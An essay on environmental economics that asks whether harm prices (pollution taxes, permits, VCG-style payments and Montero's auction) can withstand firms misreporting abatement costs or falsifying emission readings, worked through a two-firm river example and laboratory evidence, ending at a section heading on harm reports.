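# Can a price on harm withstand misreporting and manipulated measurement?

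## What a harm price must know, and how agents can distort it

An externality is a harm or benefit to other people that a party has no reason to count when it acts, because no market charges or rewards it for the effect. The standard example is a factory that discharges waste into a river and cuts a downstream farm's profits. The factory's owner weighs wages and fuel but not the farm's loss, so the river ends up dirtier than if one person owned both businesses. Bohm and Russell (1985), in *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Policy Instruments*, trace the economists' remedy to the 1920s, when Arthur Pigou suggested taxing harmful external effects and subsidising beneficial ones. A Pigouvian tax charges the factory for each unit it discharges, at a rate equal to the loss that one more unit would cause everyone else.

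Such a tax is one kind of harm price, which is any payment a regulator charges an agent for the damage its actions do to others. The agent can be a firm, a person or a program, and the regulator is whoever sets the rules and collects the money. Most of the theory was developed for pollution, so the agents below are firms and the harm is emissions, but the reasoning also applies to other harms that someone can count in units.

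With tradable permits, the regulator fixes the quantity of emissions, and trading between firms sets the price. Each permit entitles its holder to emit one unit, and the regulator can auction the permits or give them away. *Reducing Inefficiency in Carbon Auctions with Imperfect Competition* (2019) points out that a regulator who instead sells permits at a fixed price to anyone willing to pay has in effect set a tax.

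To set the right tax or number of permits, the regulator has to compare a damage function with an abatement cost function. The damage function gives the total loss to the harmed parties at each level of the harmful quantity. In the river example, *Incentives for Pollution Control* measures damage as the farm's profit with clean water minus its profit at the actual level of pollution. This gap grows faster as the water gets dirtier. The abatement cost function gives what an agent must spend to reduce its harm to a given level, for instance on filters or the labour to run them. The efficient outcome is the level and division of harm that minimize the sum of damage and abatement costs. At that outcome, the last unit each firm cleans up costs the same at every firm, and that cost equals the damage the unit would have done.

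The correct price is therefore the damage done by one more unit at the efficient total, and that total depends on the cost of abatement, so a regulator who knows the damage function perfectly may still be unable to set the price. The exception is damage that rises in strict proportion to the harmful quantity. Each unit then does the same damage whatever the total, and the regulator can set the price without asking the firms anything. Choosing a number of permits instead of a tax does not avoid the general problem. Caffera and Stranlund, in *Imperfectly Enforceable Pollution Tax with Asymmetric Information*, cite Martin Weitzman's 1974 observation that setting the right quantity takes exactly the same information as setting the right price.

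### Who knows what

A firm knows its own abatement costs or can find them out, while an outsider can see at most the equipment. In *Tell the Truth or Not?*, Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2019) consider these costs harder for a regulator to learn than environmental damage, because economists now have many methods for valuing damage but nothing comparable for estimating a firm's abatement costs.

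The people who suffer damage are the first to know about it. A farmer knows how dirty water affects the farm's profits, but one who expects compensation has a motive to overstate the damage. Much of the research on cost reports avoids this problem by assuming that the regulator can estimate the damage function, at least over the range that matters.

The harmful quantity is a different sort of unknown because it has to be measured with an instrument. Rausser and Howitt note that externalities produce no market signal, so a public agency needs some system of observation and has to decide how precise to make it. Bohm and Russell explain that this is hard for pollution because most discharges are invisible to the unaided senses and generally can't be traced to their source once they have left the pipe. The regulator must therefore measure at or before the point of exit, which often means installing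 equipment on the premises of the firm being charged. *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1980) sets these difficulties aside by assuming that the regulator can monitor emissions at no cost, and its results on honest reporting depend on that assumption.

### False reports and falsified readings

A report is a statement of private information to the regulator, and a firm can make a false one as easily as a true one, for example by writing 6 on the form instead of 12. The regulator can influence what the firm reports only through the consequences it attaches to each answer. If the honest answer always brings the lowest bill, the firm has no reason to lie.

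Falsification means spending effort to change a measurement without changing the harm. A firm might dilute a sample, move a sensor or pay the person who reads it. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom the plants chose and paid systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, when the true figures were typically higher. Unlike a false report, falsification leaves altered evidence, and it has a cost. If the tax is 7 per unit, a firm will spend up to 7 to hide one unit, so a higher harm price makes more falsification worthwhile. A rule that gets every firm to report its costs honestly will still charge the wrong amount if someone has tampered with the reading.

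### What a payment rule should achieve

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns reports into charges and limits. Economists judge a mechanism partly by the kind of honesty it secures. Dominant-strategy truthfulness means that an honest report is an agent's best choice whatever the other agents report. Bayes-Nash truthfulness means that an honest report is best on average, over all the costs the others might have, provided the others are honest too. This is a weaker property because it depends on each agent's beliefs about the others' costs and its confidence that they are reporting honestly.

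Budget balance means the mechanism pays out exactly as much as it collects. Requate and colleagues note that a regulator who must balance the budget can reach only a second-best outcome, except in special cases. Voluntary participation means joining the mechanism leaves no one worse off than staying out. A firm that now pollutes for free would opt out of almost any harm price if it could, so the regulator usually needs the power to compel it to join or the money to compensate it.

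### Two firms with a reason to lie

Suppose two firms discharge the same substance into one river. With no price on emissions, firm 1 would emit 12 units and firm 2 would emit 9. If they cut their emissions to x1 and x2, their abatement costs are (12 − x1)²/2 and (9 − x2)²/2, so the first small cut costs almost nothing and each further cut of the same size costs more. The damage from their total emissions, X = x1 + x2, is X²/2.

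The marginal figures are easy to read off. Emitting one unit less costs firm 1 about 12 − x1 and firm 2 about 9 − x2, and it spares the harmed parties about X. At the efficient outcome all of these are equal:

12 − x1 = X and 9 − x2 = X.

Adding the two equations gives 21 − X = 2X, so X = 7, with x1 = 5 and x2 = 2. The right price is also 7. Each firm spends 24.5 on abatement and the damage is 24.5, for a total social cost of 73.5. With no price, the firms would spend nothing on abatement and the damage would be 220.5.

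A regulator who knew the numbers 12 and 9 would set a tax of 7 and could then leave the firms alone, since each would cut emissions until the last unit cleaned cost it 7. Firm 1 would pay 24.5 for abatement and 35 in tax, a total of 59.5. (The tax is a cost to the firm but only a transfer for society, so the 73.5 excludes it.) Now suppose the regulator knows the form of the cost functions but has to ask the firms for those two numbers. If they claim unpriced emissions of a1 and a2, the same algebra gives a tax of (a1 + a2)/3.

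Firm 1 now claims that it would emit only 6 units if unpriced. This makes cleaning the river look cheaper than it is, so the tax falls to (6 + 9)/3 = 5. At that price, Firm 1 minimizes its costs by emitting 7 units. Its abatement cost drops from 24.5 to 12.5. Its tax bill happens to stay at 35, since it pays 5 on each of 7 units instead of 7 on each of 5, so its total cost falls from 59.5 to 47.5. Firm 2 reported truthfully but also pays the lower tax, and it emits 4 units. The river receives 11 units instead of the 5 the regulator had planned for. Damage rises to 60.5 and social cost to 85.5.

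Firm 1 would have done even better by claiming less than 6, and firm 2 has the same motive. If both firms claim that they would emit nothing even without a tax, the tax is zero and they emit the full 21 units into the river.

Free permits reverse the incentive, so a firm can gain by overstating its unpriced emissions. Suppose the regulator uses the reports to compute each firm's efficient emissions and gives the firm that many free permits, which it can't resell. If firm 1 is honest, it gets 5 permits and bears an abatement cost of 24.5. If it claims unpriced emissions of 18, the computed total is (18 + 9)/3 = 9, and firm 1 gets 18 − 9 = 9 permits. It then has only 3 units left to clean up, at a cost of 4.5. Firm 2 gets no permits and must clean up all its emissions.

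| Rule and claim | Emissions of firms 1 and 2 | Firm 1's cost | Firm 2's cost | Damage | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, both honest | 5 and 2 | 59.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 | 73.5 |
| Tax, firm 1 claims 6 | 7 and 4 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 60.5 | 85.5 |
| Free permits, both honest | 5 and 2 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 73.5 |
| Free permits, firm 1 claims 18 | 9 and 0 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 85.5 |

Social cost is 85.5 under both lies only by coincidence, and the victims differ. Understating costs under a tax helps the other polluter at the expense of the harmed parties, while overstating them under free permits hurts both. Firm 2 might therefore complain only in the second case.

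The ban on resale simplifies the arithmetic, and lifting it would not help much. With nine permits in circulation, the market would clear at a price of 6. Firm 1 would use six of its nine permits and sell three for a total of 18, exactly enough to cover its abatement cost. Trade would divide the abatement efficiently between the firms and lower social cost to 76.5, but the total number of permits would stay inflated and lying would be more profitable than under the ban. With or without trade, if both firms exaggerate without restraint, they can reach claims of 33 and 30, at which they receive 12 and 9 permits and neither firm abates at all.

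Kwerel (1977), in *To Tell the Truth*, identified both the incentive to understate abatement costs under a pure tax and the incentive to overstate them under permits alone, and proposed combining permits with subsidies to cancel them. He argued that under the tax, whatever other firms report, a firm does at least as well by reporting lower marginal costs than it had planned to, so the regulator learns nothing useful by asking. Hiding from firms how their answers will be used probably would not solve the problem. Dasgupta and colleagues concede that firms might then tell the truth for lack of a better strategy, but think it more likely that firms would exaggerate the cost of avoiding pollution.

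There is some evidence of this from practice. Before the United States began trading permits for sulphur dioxide, the Environmental Protection Agency surveyed polluters about their abatement costs to set the cap. According to Requate and colleagues, the firms' figures were too high, so forecasts of the permit price were far too high and the agency set the cap much too loosely given the true cost of abatement. The errors are in the direction the permit example predicts, but they are weak evidence of lying, because Requate and colleagues allow that the firms may have overestimated their costs and not just over-reported them.

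### When emissions must match the report

Firm 1's false claim that its unpriced emissions are 6 implies that it will emit 1 unit under a tax of 5, but the meter then shows 7. A regulator with a working meter would notice the mismatch and could require the firm to emit only the 1 unit its claim implied.

*Emissions Charge and Asymmetric Information* (Bulckaen, 1997) works out what happens when the regulator requires each firm to emit "consistently", meaning at the level where its reported marginal abatement cost equals the tax. A low report still lowers the tax, but it also commits the firm to extra cleaning that costs more than it reported. Past some point, the extra cleaning costs more than the firm saves in tax, which limits the incentive to understate.

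In the example, the limit is quite tight. If firm 1 claims 6 and has to emit 1 unit, it pays 5 in tax and 60.5 for abatement, a total of 65.5, which is more than the 59.5 it would pay if it reported honestly. If firm 2 is truthful, firm 1's best claim is 10.125, which lowers the tax to 6.375 and firm 1's cost to about 57.9. If both firms misreport as far as is profitable, they settle on claims of 10 and 8, the tax is 6, and emissions are 4 and 2. Social cost is then 74.5, only 1 above the minimum, whereas unrestrained lying under the plain tax would raise it to 220.5.

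How much firms still shade their reports depends on the shapes of the curves. Bulckaen finds that shading shrinks towards zero as the marginal damage curve flattens, because a lie then barely moves the tax. When damage is strictly proportional to emissions, a firm does best by reporting truthfully. A fairly flat marginal cost curve also helps, since even a modest understatement then commits the firm to a large cut in emissions. Bulckaen also argues that to find its best lie, a firm has to reconstruct the regulator's calculation, including the damage function and every other firm's report. But a firm that cannot do this may still know whether to overstate or understate.

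In a laboratory experiment by Requate and colleagues, 623 undergraduates in Malaysia played firms in industries of one, two or three. All firms had the same cost schedule except for their unpriced emissions, which only the firm itself knew, and damage was quadratic, as in the example. When permits were free, players overstated their unpriced emissions, and the results were the least efficient of the rules tested. When players had to pay the full price for permits, they understated their unpriced emissions. This second treatment is in effect Bulckaen's case, not Kwerel's, because each player's emissions had to equal the permits that its report earned.

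How much firms understated depended heavily on the number of firms in the industry. With two or three firms, reports under paid permits came close to the truth and efficiency was almost perfect. In the example, too, a lone firm with unpriced emissions of 12 would do best to claim 8, a third below the truth, but once it shares the river with firm 2 it claims 10, because its report now moves the price less. Requate and colleagues take this as good news for regulators, who could simply ask firms to report and then auction permits at full price. I am more cautious about real industries, where a firm's secret is an entire cost curve and not one number.

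 Real cost curves also offer more room for a lie that the permit count would not expose.

Bulckaen's result depends on the regulator's ability to hold firms to the emissions their reports imply. Caffera and Stranlund drop that assumption. In their model an inspector arrives with some probability, and a firm caught emitting more than the level consistent with its report owes the tax and a fine on every excess unit. The firm still understates its costs, by more than it would under perfect enforcement. The understatement is certain to be limited only if the expected penalty is high enough to keep the firm at its consistent level, which requires an expected penalty above the tax. When both firms in the example understate their costs, firm 1's report commits it to 4 units of emissions. At that level, emitting one more unit would save it 8, while the tax is 6. If inspectors come one time in four,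 the tax and fine on each excess unit must total at least 32 to keep firm 1 at 4 units.

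## Payment rules that make honest cost reports the best choice

Economists who design payment rules for honest cost reports usually assume that the regulator knows the damage function and measures emissions perfectly. The regulator then only needs to learn the firms' abatement costs, which are 12 and 9 in the two-firm example.

### Kwerel's subsidy for unused licences

A tax gives firms a reason to understate their costs, and free permits give them a reason to overstate. In 1977, Kwerel designed a scheme to make these incentives offset each other. The regulator asks firms for their costs, uses the reports to compute the efficient total, and sells that many tradable licences. It also promises a subsidy for each licence a firm holds but does not use. The subsidy rate is the marginal damage at the computed total, so the reports determine both the number of licences and the subsidy.

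In the example, if the claims add up to A, there are L = A/3 licences, and the subsidy for each unused one is also L. If the firms use all the licences, the licence price equals the cost of the last unit they clean up, (21 − L)/2. But no one will sell a licence for less than the subsidy, so the price can't fall below L. The price is therefore the larger of (21 − L)/2 and L.

| Claims add up to | Licences | Subsidy | Licence price | Emissions of firms 1 and 2 | Firm 1's cost | Firm 2's cost | Social cost |
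|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 4 and 1 | 64 | 40 | 76.5 |
| 21 (the truth) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 and 2 | 59.5 | 38.5 | 73.5 |
| 27 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 and 0 | 67.5 | 40.5 | 85.5 |

Claims that are too low make licences scarce, and claims that are too high raise the subsidy and therefore the price floor. Either way, the firms pay more. A firm that must buy all its licences wants the lowest possible price, which it gets when the claims add up to the true total.

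This is also where the scheme is weakest, because a firm cares about the total, not its own entry. If firm 1 expects firm 2 to claim 3 too little, it does best to claim 3 too much. If it guessed right, the two errors cancel. But if both firms expect the other to understate and both add 3, the claims reach 27 and everyone lands in the bottom row. If both expect exaggeration and subtract 3, they land in the top row. Honesty is therefore a firm's best choice only if it expects the others to be honest. Dasgupta and colleagues don't regard this as a serious defect, but point out that a regulator can do better.

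A more serious complaint is that the scheme needs a competitive licence market, and therefore many firms. The table assumes that each firm treats the licence price as beyond its control, which is hard to believe when there are only two. Suppose firm 1 claims 10.125 and firm 2 is honest. The regulator then sells 6.375 licences with a subsidy of 6.375. If firm 1 bought as many as it wanted at the going price, scarcity would push that price up to about 7.3. But if it buys only 3.75, the price stays at 6.375 and firm 1's total cost is about 57.9, compared with 59.5 for honesty. The same lie is the most profitable one under a tax when the regulator forces firms to emit what their reports imply. In both cases firm 1 lowers the price it pays by cleaning up more than it otherwise would.

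The scheme also requires a unit of pollution to do the same damage whichever firm discharges it. If firm 1 discharges just above the farm's water intake and firm 2 discharges far below it, the two firms should pay different prices for a licence. Dasgupta and colleagues expect such price differences to lead to a black market, in which the firm with the cheaper licences sells them to the other.

### A tax that reproduces the social objective

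The alternative that Dasgupta and colleagues offer adapts an idea that William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves had developed for auctions and public goods. The regulator again collects cost reports and uses them to compute a plan, which assigns each firm j an emission level x*_j. Firm i then pays

T_i = D(x_i, x*_−i) + Σ C_j(x*_j) + A_i, with the sum taken over all firms j other than i.

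The first term is the damage that would result if firm i emitted what its meter shows, x_i, while the other firms kept to their planned levels, x*_−i. The second is the other firms' abatement cost under the plan, calculated from their own reports. The last term, A_i, can be any amount that does not depend on firm i's report.

To see why lying can't pay, add the firm's own abatement cost to its tax. The firm bears

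C_i(x_i) + D(x_i, x*_−i) + Σ C_j(x*_j) + A_i.

Apart from A_i, which the firm can't influence, this is the total social cost, which consists of the firm's own abatement cost, the other firms' abatement costs, and the damage. The firm affects this total by choosing its own emissions and by filing a report that changes the other firms' planned emissions. If firm i's report is true, the regulator's plan minimizes the same total. A firm that reports honestly and follows the plan therefore reaches the lowest total that any combination of emissions could give, and a false report can't reduce it further.

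If firm 2 lies, the sum contains its false costs instead of its true ones, but firm 1 still does best by reporting its own costs honestly, so that the regulator minimizes that sum correctly. Honesty is therefore each firm's best choice whatever the others report, a property called dominant-strategy truthfulness. The argument doesn't require many firms or interchangeable pollutants, and Dasgupta and colleagues note that it also doesn't require Kwerel's assumption that costs and damage are convex, meaning that they rise ever more steeply.

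A natural choice for A_i is to subtract the costs that everyone else would have borne if firm i did not exist. The tax then equals the loss that firm i's presence imposes on everyone else, which is called a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment. Without firm 1 on the river, firm 2 would emit 4.5 units, and its abatement cost and the damage would each be 10.125, for a total of 20.25. With firm 1 present, firm 2 spends 24.5 on abatement and the damage is also 24.5, for a total of 49. Firm 1 therefore pays 49 − 20.25 = 28.75 in tax. It also spends 24.5 on its own abatement, so its total cost is 53.25.

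Now suppose firm 1 claims 6, the lie that saved it 12 under the plain tax. The regulator's plan then allows firm 1 to emit 1 unit and firm 2 to emit 4. Firm 1 is free to depart from the plan and pay for the damage, and its best choice is to emit 4 units. Its tax falls from 28.75 to 24.25, but its abatement cost rises from 24.5 to 32, for a total of 56.25. That is 3 more than with an honest report, and the lie raises the social cost by the same amount, from 73.5 to 76.5. Claiming 18 also leaves firm 1 with a total of 56.25, because the plan then allows firm 2 no emissions and firm 1 pays for the extra abatement this forces on firm 2.

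Half of firm 1's 28.75 charge is for harm to the farm, since its presence raises the damage by 14.375. The other half is for the equal increase in firm 2's abatement cost, since firm 2 has to clean up more when it shares the river. The regulator can't simply pass this second half on to firm 2 as compensation, because the size of that payment would depend on the costs firm 2 reports, and firm 2 would have a reason to exaggerate them.

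For this reason the budget does not balance. Firm 2 pays 13 by the same calculation, so the regulator collects 41.75 against damage of 24.5. After compensating the farm in full, the regulator has 17.25 left, which it must spend in a way that no firm's report can influence. Requate and colleagues suggest giving such a surplus to consumers in fixed sums. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, a regulator that insists on a balanced budget must give up dominant-strategy truthfulness and accept that honesty is best only when others are honest. They add that Kwerel's scheme has only this weaker property and does not balance the budget either.

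The regulator would also have to compel firm 1 to join, since the firm bears no cost if it stays out and pollutes. Baliga and Maskin (2003) argue in *Mechanism design for the environment* that any efficient scheme must compel participation when nobody can be excluded from the effects of the pollution.

Dasgupta and colleagues also work out what a regulator should do if it can't ask the firms anything. It should charge each firm the average damage its emissions would do plus the average abatement cost of the other firms, with both averages taken over all the costs those firms might have. Each firm again faces the social objective, but only in expectation. The result is usually worse than with reports, because firm 1's emissions can't respond to firm 2's actual costs. But the loss becomes negligible relative to the benefit when there are many firms and their costs are independent draws from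 one known distribution, because the actual mix of costs will be close to the expected mix. Cost reports are therefore most useful when only a few firms share the water.

### Montero's auction

A regulator would find it hard to explain to a firm why its tax bill includes a competitor's abatement costs. Montero (2008), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, reaches the same payments by having the regulator auction licences through sealed bids and then return part of the money. In the example, the auction works as follows.

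1. Each firm submits a schedule that states how many licences it would buy at each price p. An honest schedule is just the firm's marginal abatement cost curve read sideways, so firm 1 bids for 12 − p licences and firm 2 for 9 − p.
2. The regulator does not fix the number of licences in advance. At each price it offers the quantity at which marginal damage equals that price. Marginal damage in the example equals total emissions, so it offers p licences at price p.
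3. The regulator finds the price at which bids match supply: (12 − p) + (9 − p) = p, which gives p = 7. Firm 1 receives 5 licences and owes 35, and firm 2 receives 2 and owes 14.
4. The regulator pays 6.25 back to firm 1 and 1 back to firm 2, so that they pay 28.75 and 13, their VCG payments.

The regulator calculates the paybacks in step 4 separately for each firm. For firm 1, it subtracts firm 2's bid from the supply, which leaves p − (9 − p) = 2p − 9 licences available to firm 1 at price p. The price therefore starts at 4.5 for the first fraction of a licence and rises steadily to 7 at five licences. The average is 5.75, so the five licences come to 28.75. Firm 1 has paid 7 for each, or 35 in total, and the regulator refunds the difference. For firm 2, the price starts at 6, because firm 1 alone would emit 6 units at that price, and the total for two licences is 13.

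In the notation of Requate and colleagues, the fraction returned to firm i is

β_i = 1 − D_i(l_i) / (l_i × D′_i(l_i)),

where l_i is the number of licences the firm receives, D′_i is the rising price schedule just described, and D_i is the area under it up to l_i. Firm 1 gets back about 18% of what it paid and firm 2 about 7%.

The payback removes the motive to shade a bid. In an ordinary auction with one price for all, bidding for fewer licences lowers the price firm 1 pays for each one it still buys. With the payback, its total bill is the area under a schedule that depends only on the damage function and firm 2's bid. Firm 1's own bid determines only how far along this schedule it goes. Each further licence adds to its bill exactly what that licence costs everyone else, so firm 1 wants to stop where that amount equals its own marginal abatement cost, and an honest bid stops it there. This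 holds whatever firm 2 bids and, Montero claims, even if the firms collude.

The amount the regulator must return to a firm depends on how far that firm can move the price. If damage is proportional to emissions, no firm can move the price, so the payback is zero and the auction amounts to a fixed tax. If there is only one firm and damage grows with the square of emissions, the firm gets back exactly half of what it paid. For example, if firm 1 were alone on the river, it would buy 6 licences at 6 each and get back 18 of the 36 it paid. Paybacks shrink quickly as firms are added. In the industries that Requate and colleagues studied, they were roughly 5% to 20% with two firms and 1% to 10% with three. With dozens of similar bidders, the payback would be negligible.

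Montero also claims that the auction gives firms the right incentive to invest in research and development, and the example supports this. Suppose a new process would cut firm 1's unpriced emissions from 12 to 9. The minimum social cost would fall from 73.5 to 54, so the process is worth 19.5 to society. Under the auction, firm 1's cost would also fall by 19.5, from 53.25 to 33.75. If it had to pay the full price for its licences and reported honestly, its cost would fall by 23.5, from 59.5 to 36. This fall is larger because the process also lowers the price of the licences the firm still needs, so the firm would be willing to spend more on the process than it is worth to society.

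According to Requate and colleagues, Montero shows that Kwerel's scheme works only under special conditions, and that the tax of Dasgupta and colleagues doesn't divide emissions efficiently if the total number of permits is fixed. A later paper, *An Auction Mechanism for the Commons*, extends the auction to licences that firms can't resell and to cases where firms harm one another directly.

The auction still requires the regulator to measure emissions. To stop a firm with five licences from emitting twelve units, the regulator has to measure each firm's emissions, unless it relies on the measured total instead, as *A Montero auction mechanism for regulating unobserved use of the commons* proposes.

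Firms also need to know their own abatement costs, but Ollikka notes in *Essays on auction mechanisms and information in regulating pollution* that they may lack accurate information about them. A rule that rewards honesty gets a firm to report what it believes, and an honest mistake does the same damage as a lie. If firm 1 mistakenly believed its unpriced emissions were 15, the auction would issue 8 licences instead of 7.

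### The auction in the laboratory

Requate and colleagues used the student experiment in Malaysia already described to compare Montero's auction with free permits and permits at full price. They tried each of the three rules in nine industries, for a total of 27 treatments. A firm's true unpriced emissions were 18, 22 or 26 units, and the student playing the firm had to report this number to the regulator. After three practice rounds, students played 20 rounds and were paid for four of them, picked at random at the end.

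The experimenters told students that the regulator would set permits, price and refund "according to a specific rule", without trying to teach them the theory behind it. Students could enter a possible report and a guess about the other firms' reports into an on-screen calculator to see the resulting profit. In two-firm industries with refunds, the instructions added that the regulator would return roughly 10% to 15% of what a firm spent on permits.

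The table gives results for the second half of the game, after students had time to learn. The percentages are the average gaps between reported and true unpriced emissions. Efficiency is the lowest possible social cost divided by the actual social cost, so 1 is perfect. Each range covers all the industries of that size.

| Rule | One firm | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free permits: reports | +93% to +100% | +162% to +246% | +221% to +296% |
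| Free permits: efficiency | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.32 to 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| Full price: reports | −33% to −29% | −15% to −3% | −12% to −7% |
| Full price: efficiency | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Montero's paybacks: reports | −1% to 0% | −3% to +8% | −2% to −1% |
| Montero's paybacks: efficiency | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 0.99 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

Under paybacks, reports stayed close to the truth in every size of industry, as the theory predicts, and Requate and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that students were reporting truthfully. Under both paybacks and full price, reports were already statistically indistinguishable from the predicted ones in the first five rounds. Under free permits with three firms, this took more than ten rounds, probably because the most profitable lie was so large that students needed time to reach it.

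The experiment shows little benefit from the paybacks once a second firm is present. For a lone firm, they raised efficiency from about 0.9 to almost 1. With two or three firms, Requate and colleagues found no systematic difference in efficiency between paybacks and full price, and in the industry with two identical firms the paybacks did slightly worse (0.92 against 0.97). In the two-firm river, too, paybacks could save at most 1, the small loss that shading causes when emissions must match the reports.

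The calculator limits how far the result generalizes. It let students find the best report by trial and error, so the experiment confirms that honesty is the most profitable answer and that people discover this when they can test the alternatives without losing money. A real firm would bid once or a few times, for large sums, relying on a regulator's assurance that honesty is most profitable. It would also submit a whole schedule, and Requate and colleagues leave open whether the auction would work as well in that case.

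### Firms that set each other's prices

Firm 2 probably knows more about firm 1's costs than the regulator does, because firms in the same trade buy similar equipment and hire from the same pool of engineers. Duggan and Roberts (2002), in *Implementing the Efficient Allocation of Pollution*, assume the extreme case, in which the firms know one another's costs perfectly and the regulator knows only the damage function and each firm's emissions.

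In their mechanism no firm reports its own costs. Each firm buys a quantity of emissions for itself and forecasts the quantity that its neighbour will buy. (With more than two firms, they stand in a circle, and each forecasts for the next one along.) Let q1 and q2 be the purchases in the example, f1 firm 2's forecast of q1, and f2 firm 1's forecast of q2. Firm 1 pays

q1 × (f1 + q2) + |f2 − q2|.

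The bracket is firm 1's price, which equals the marginal damage at the total implied by firm 2's two numbers. Firm 1 can't influence either number, so it buys until its marginal abatement cost equals that price. The last term is a fine for forecasting firm 2's purchase wrongly. Each firm can avoid its fine by forecasting correctly, so f1 ends up equal to q1 and f2 to q2. Both firms then face the true marginal damage of the actual total. This happens only at the efficient outcome, where firm 1 buys 5, firm 2 buys 2, and each pays 7 per unit.

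Firm 1 bears 59.5 here, as it would under an honest tax. It gets no discount because it has no power over the price that a payback would have to offset. The mechanism also charges different prices to firms whose emissions do different damage, which isn't possible with Kwerel's single licence price.

Duggan and Roberts claim two advantages over the tax of Dasgupta and colleagues. The first is that their mechanism has a single equilibrium. Under the tax, honesty is always a best choice, but it may not be the only one, so the firms can settle on lies that lead to a bad outcome. In the river example, suppose firm 1 claims that it would emit 18 units if emissions were free, and firm 2 claims that it would emit none. Firm 2's planned emissions are then zero whatever firm 1 claims, so firm 1 loses nothing by lying. Given firm 1's claim, zero is also the right plan for firm 2, so firm 2 loses nothing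 either. Firm 1 then emits 6 units and firm 2 none, at a social cost of 76.5. Neither firm would gain or lose by switching to the truth, but a firm with any doubt about what the other will claim does better to be honest, so this equilibrium seems unlikely to last.

Budget balance is the more important advantage in practice. With three or more firms, the regulator can subtract from each firm's bill the amount owed by the firm behind it in the circle, which forecasts its purchase. This deduction doesn't depend on anything the firm receiving it chooses, so it doesn't change that firm's incentives. In equilibrium the payments sum to zero, and with a further set of forecasts they do so even when firms make mistakes. The money then stays within the industry, and the farm receives nothing.

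A different adjustment makes firms willing to join. The regulator gives each firm a rebate equal to its price times its emissions before regulation, so the firm pays only for increases and earns money on reductions. Firm 1 could keep emitting 12 units at no charge, so it can't lose by joining. It would instead cut to 5, collect 7 × 7 = 49 and spend 24.5 on abatement. Firm 2 would also collect 49. The regulator has to fund these payments, which total 98, half the damage the scheme prevents.

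All of this depends on accurate forecasts. If firm 2 wrongly expects firm 1 to buy 6 units, firm 1's price rises to 8. Firm 2 might also overstate its forecast on purpose. If firm 1 has already committed to 5 units, a forecast that is 1 too high costs firm 2 a fine of 1 and firm 1 an extra 5. A firm that gains when its competitor is weakened could find that worthwhile, although the regulator can respond by raising the fine. In an earlier draft of the paper, Duggan and Roberts (1999) drop the assumption that firms know each other's costs. They ask each firm for its probabilistic beliefs about its neighbour, and they bring back VCG payments as a threat that takes effect only if someone departs from the equilibrium. Honesty is then best on average, provided that others are honest.

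### Uncertainty about which lie would pay

All these rules use payments to make honesty the best choice, but some regulators have no way to collect a payment after every report. Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, propose a method that doesn't require one. They model a network of agents, such as firms that do related research, who put effort into several activities and benefit from their neighbours' efforts. A planner wants to set one public price for each activity to maximize total welfare, but the best prices depend on costs that only the agents know. The planner polls one randomly chosen agent at a time and adjusts the prices slightly after each answer. An agent that understands this has a reason to distort its answer so that prices move in its favour.

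To profit from a false report, an agent has to know whether to overstate or understate. In this model, the profitable direction depends on the agent's place in the network, particularly on how much of its benefit comes from its neighbours rather than its own activity. Most agents can't see enough of the network to tell. The planner makes it harder by sending the agent several descriptions of its surroundings and revealing only that one of them is genuine. Overstating would be profitable under one of these descriptions, and understating under another.

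The river example can illustrate the logic, although Zhang and colleagues do not discuss pollution. Suppose the regulator collects the cost reports first and announces only afterwards whether it will impose a tax or hand out free permits, so Firm 1 has to consider both rules when it chooses what to claim. Compared with reporting honestly, claiming 6 saves it 12 if there is a tax but costs it an extra 36 if permits are free. Claiming 18 saves it 20 if permits are free but costs it an extra 8 under a tax. Every false report leaves the firm worse off than an honest one under at least one of the two rules, even if it gains under the other.

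Whether this deters firm 1 depends on its attitude to ambiguity, which is uncertainty that one can't put probabilities on. An ambiguity-averse agent judges each option by its worst case. If firm 1 compares each claim with the honest one and considers only the worst case, it will tell the truth. But if it treats the two rules as equally likely, claiming 18 gains it 6 on average, so it will exaggerate. It will also exaggerate if it is optimistic and counts on free permits. Dasgupta and colleagues predicted much the same of firms that don't know how the regulator will use their answers.

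Zhang and colleagues find this pattern in their own model. They prove that an agent that maximizes its worst-case gain over honesty reports almost truthfully, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the planner's price steps. An optimistic agent overstates its preference for the activity, and an agent that merges the descriptions into a single average belief understates it. The proof requires that the agent can lie only by scaling its true answer up or down, and that the planner knows limits on what the answer could be. Without tight limits, even an ambiguity-averse agent may lie, because a large enough lie can be better for it than honesty under every description.

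Zhang and colleagues describe ambiguity aversion as well documented in real decisions. That may be true of people faced with an unfamiliar gamble, but it is less clear for a company that employs analysts to put probabilities on what regulators will do. Their simulations can't show whether companies are ambiguity-averse, because they assume that agents are. Repetition could also weaken the effect, since a firm that has seen which rule followed several rounds of reports would start to form expectations, and could then lie in the direction that usually benefits it. For agents who maximize their expected payoff, Zhang and colleagues go back to a Groves payment, the kind of charge that Dasgupta and colleagues had adapted for pollution in 1980.

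## Reports of the harm, by those who suffer it and those who cause it

The payment rules described so far take the damage function as given. Khezr and MacKenzie, in *An efficient and implementable auction for environmental rights*, avoid needing one by letting politicians set the maximum number of permits. In the basic version of their auction, each firm offers one price for all the permits it could use, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. If too few permits remain to fill the last order, the auctioneer withholds them. A firm's bid then never sets the price it pays, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. The permits go to the firms that value them most, but politicians can't learn from the auction whether they chose the right number.

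To find that out, the regulator has to ask the people who suffer the damage. Suppose a factory wants to run an extra production line for one season. The line would earn it 10, and the discharge would cost a farm downstream 6. Running the line is efficient because it produces a net gain of 4. The regulator knows neither number and asks for both.

### Three ways to treat the farm's claim

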